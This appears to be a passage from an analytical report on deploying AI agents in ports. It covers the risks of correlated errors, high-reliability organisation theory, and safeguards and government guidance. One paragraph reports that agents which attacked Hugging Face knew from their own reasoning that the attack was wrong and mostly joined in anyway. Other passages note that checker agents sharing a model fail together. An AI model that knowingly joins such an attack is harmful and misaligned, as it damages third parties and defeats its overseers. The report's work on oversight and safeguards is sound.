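Suppose the record of a consignment passes from an exporter to a freight forwarder, then to a shipping line, a terminal, a haulier and an importer. That makes five handovers. If an agent makes a mistake at 2 percent of handovers, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a consignment meets at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or 9.6 percent.

If checks catch 80 percent of these errors and staff correct them, about 2 percent of consignments still go through wrong. With 1,000 consignments a day, roughly 96 have an error and staff correct 77 of them. At ten minutes each, this takes about 13 hours, which two people on eight-hour shifts could manage. The load would also be steady, since between about 78 and 115 consignments would have an error on 95 days out of 100.

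False alarms add to the work. If the checks also flag 5 percent of the 904 correct consignments, staff have another 45 to review, which takes seven and a half hours if each takes as long as a real correction. The two people would then be short of time every day. A check that seems accurate can therefore still create more work than staff can handle. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

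The calculation fails when errors are correlated. Suppose each handover still goes wrong 2 percent of the time, but the mistakes arrive in whole days. On one day in fifty, the agent at that handover misreads a changed customs rule and gets every consignment wrong. The long-run average does not change:

| | Independent errors | Errors that come in whole days |
|---|---|---|
| Average consignments with an error, per day | 96 | 96 |
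| Pattern | About 96 every day | 1,000 on about one day in ten, otherwise none |
| Corrections on a bad day, if checks catch 80 percent | 77 | 800 |
| Staff time on a bad day | 13 hours | 133 hours |
| Consignments that go through wrong on a bad day | 19 | 200 |

The same two people would need more than eight days to clear the work from one bad day, and another bad day would more likely than not arrive before they finished. A manager who planned staffing from the average would expect two people to have time to spare, but their backlog would grow. The importers would also have 200 wrong deliveries on one day instead of 19.

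The checker may also catch fewer than 80 percent of errors. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it may misread the same rule. If it caught only one in ten on a day with 1,000 errors, 900 consignments would go through wrong.

Correlated errors are at least easier to notice. When every consignment is wrong, checking any one of them will reveal the fault, and engineers may be able to correct hundreds of electronic records at once. But somebody has to check before the lorries leave, and a random check is likely to miss a mistake that affects only a small group, such as the one in the PortAgent program that misapplied the route for dangerous goods. If two consignments in a thousand carry such goods, a random check of 20 will miss both about 96 percent of the time.

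### The reply to Perrow

Charles Perrow expected errors in complex, tightly coupled systems to spread quickly and in unforeseen ways. He saw no easy way to give such systems both the local freedom and the central control they need. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to manage both. They looked at air traffic control, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and an electricity company, all of which ran hazardous operations for long periods with few serious accidents.

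*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers, where planes land about a minute apart on a crowded deck. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can and must suspend landings if they see a danger. Crews train constantly, partly because experienced people keep leaving, and several people watch the same step.

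*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) explained how an organisation can resolve the dilemma by being centralised at some times and decentralised at others. In quiet periods it follows rank and written procedure. When the pace rises, rank matters less and decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. In an emergency everyone has a rehearsed role. This works as long as members know when to switch.

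Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested both views on the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation and looked like a success for the high-reliability school. Sagan found a long series of near-accidents in the records, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's view. Some of the danger came from the backups. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, partly to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with nuclear weapons on board. If the crash had also cut the station's communications, it might have been mistaken for an attack.

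Ports meet some of the conditions for high reliability that the Berkeley group described. Nagoya's dockworkers used paper to keep ships moving without a written procedure, the kind of skill the group admired. But aircraft carriers do not have to make a profit, while a terminal under commercial pressure may reward speed, as Auckland's bonus scheme did. High reliability also depends on people knowing one another's work, and that knowledge fades when software does the work for years.

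It is uncertain how far the reply applies to agents. Agents can follow a long procedure every time without tiring. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong and mostly joined in anyway. A sailor who sees a danger on the deck has to act on it, and that habit has to come from training and from officers who reward it. Sagan's findings also matter for plans to have one agent check another, because the checker is one more part that can fail and one more connection between the others.

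### Safeguards and what they cost

The most basic safeguard is a delay before an agent's changes take effect. Clerical work used to be slow enough for people to notice a mistake, but an agent acts in seconds. A terminal could hold an agent's changes for half an hour before sending them to hauliers, and let anyone affected object. The drawback is that a lorry could not take up a slot that had just come free. The delay seems worthwhile for changes that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a container or cancelling another firm's booking, but probably not for routine messages.

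A staged rollout limits the damage from errors that nobody predicted. McKinsey thought a step-by-step approach more likely to work in ports than a "big bang". It takes longer and means running two systems at once, as HHLA's accounts for 2026 show. Auckland's divided yard shows that where the operator sets the boundary between stages also matters. Agents make a better division possible, because a terminal could give an agent one kind of decision across the whole site, such as answering hauliers' questions about release times, and leave the other decisions with staff.

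Acceptance tests protect the buyer only if both sides fix them in advance and record the reason for any change, which Auckland's port did not do. For an agent, the buyer also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. Each repeat requires the 150 or 3,000 trials and delays the update, even if it fixes a security hole. Port automation projects take months to settle, so a buyer who expects an agent to pass in a week is probably testing too little.

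Rehearsing a manual fallback takes up little of a terminal's capacity. If a terminal that works round the clock ran one eight-hour shift by hand every three months, at half its normal speed, it would lose 16 hours of full-speed work a year, less than 0.2 percent of the total. Keeping enough people who can do the work costs more, and automation saves money mainly because the terminal no longer employs them. An operator that has budgeted for the full savings has no money left for a fallback. Some terminals could share a trained reserve, as Hamburg's operators share a labour pool, but a fault that hit all of them at once would leave the reserve too small.

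Stop rights let the people nearest to a problem halt the agent without waiting for permission. They also lead to unnecessary stops, and a busy terminal needs several hours to catch up after a one-hour stop. Each right should therefore be narrow enough to use without stopping everything. A clerk might freeze an agent's changes to one ship's cargo, and a haulier might block changes to its own bookings. Firms should also expect some false alarms and not punish staff for them, or staff will hesitate when a stop is needed.

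Liability agreements settle in advance who pays when an agent's mistake costs another company money. At Felixstowe, a fixed payment per hour of delay would have compensated the hauliers and given the port a reason to act sooner. Such agreements take lawyers' time to draft and probably raise charges, because whoever carries the risk will want a premium for it. They also require records of which agent did what, which firms may not want to share with rivals. If no firm will accept the risk at a reasonable price, that suggests the agent's mistakes are likely to be frequent or expensive.

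Early bargaining with workers also takes time. Under the East Coast contract, resolving a contested change can take about seven months plus a hearing. A supplier might replace its model more than once in that time, so bargaining over every version would be unworkable. An agreement on effects would last longer if it fixed the guaranteed days, the staffing of the fallback and a share of the savings, whatever model the company used. Rotterdam's 2016 deal similarly protected jobs without restricting the machines. McKinsey also advised ports to seek early input from workers' representatives, so unions are not alone in favouring early consultation.

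### What official guidance covers

Government advice on AI in infrastructure is recent and voluntary. CISA's document deals directly with equipment like that in ports, and the later one from the Australian Signals Directorate deals with agents in any organisation. They cover most of the same safeguards:

| Safeguard | CISA, December 2025 | Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Warns that tighter coupling raises the risk of cascading failure; no advice on spare time or stock | Isolate agents and limit the resources they use |
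| Staged rollout | Test away from live equipment first | Start with low-risk tasks and extend autonomy in steps |
| Acceptance tests | Set performance thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Evaluate repeatedly, at several levels of autonomy |
| Manual fallback | Return to manual work or older automation; maintain manual skills | Keep partial functions running; go back to an earlier version |
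| Stop rights | Let operators disable AI features in suppliers' products | Make agents stop and ask a person when uncertain |
| Liability | Define roles clearly before an incident | Define legal accountability and who owns the risk |
| Early bargaining | None | None |

CISA and its partners accept AI near physical equipment if people stay involved in the decisions, though they think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Qingdao's berth planning agent, which sends instructions directly to port equipment, would be hard to reconcile with either group's guidance unless a person approves its plans. That guidance doesn't bind ports in China, and Qingdao has reported no accident with the agent. Limiting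 agents strictly to low-risk tasks would also keep them from handling some of the exceptions where they could help most.

Both documents recommend checks that may be weaker than they look. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having redundant agents validate one another's output and requiring several agents to approve an action of moderate importance. If the agents share a model, their approvals are not independent. The document also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and several independent monitoring systems. Those systems would help if they also use different models.

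Newer American work fills some gaps. NIST and its partners recommend drills, a fast way to shut agents down, and a check that containment works before agents restart. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which Felixstowe's hauliers could have used. Their advice is mainly for AI developers, though they say it may suit companies that deploy agents. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out plans for NIST guidance that would cover old equipment, predictable behaviour and systems that fail safely, but it is a concept note with no detailed rules yet. Liability is even less settled. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

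The guidance doesn't mention bargaining, which is understandable because cybersecurity agencies wrote most of it. But CISA's list of people an operator should involve in governing AI includes senior leaders, technical experts, cybersecurity teams and suppliers, and leaves out workers' representatives. An operator could follow the list in full and still end up in the same situation as Montevideo's terminal.

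The guidance also addresses each organisation separately, while the worst port failures spread from one to another. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers which AI their products contain and where it runs. Each company in a port could learn about its own exposure this way, but none would find out that the terminal, the customs broker and most of the hauliers depended on the same model. A port authority could collect the answers at little expense, but the firms would have to agree to disclose them, and some would probably regard their choice of supplier as a trade secret.
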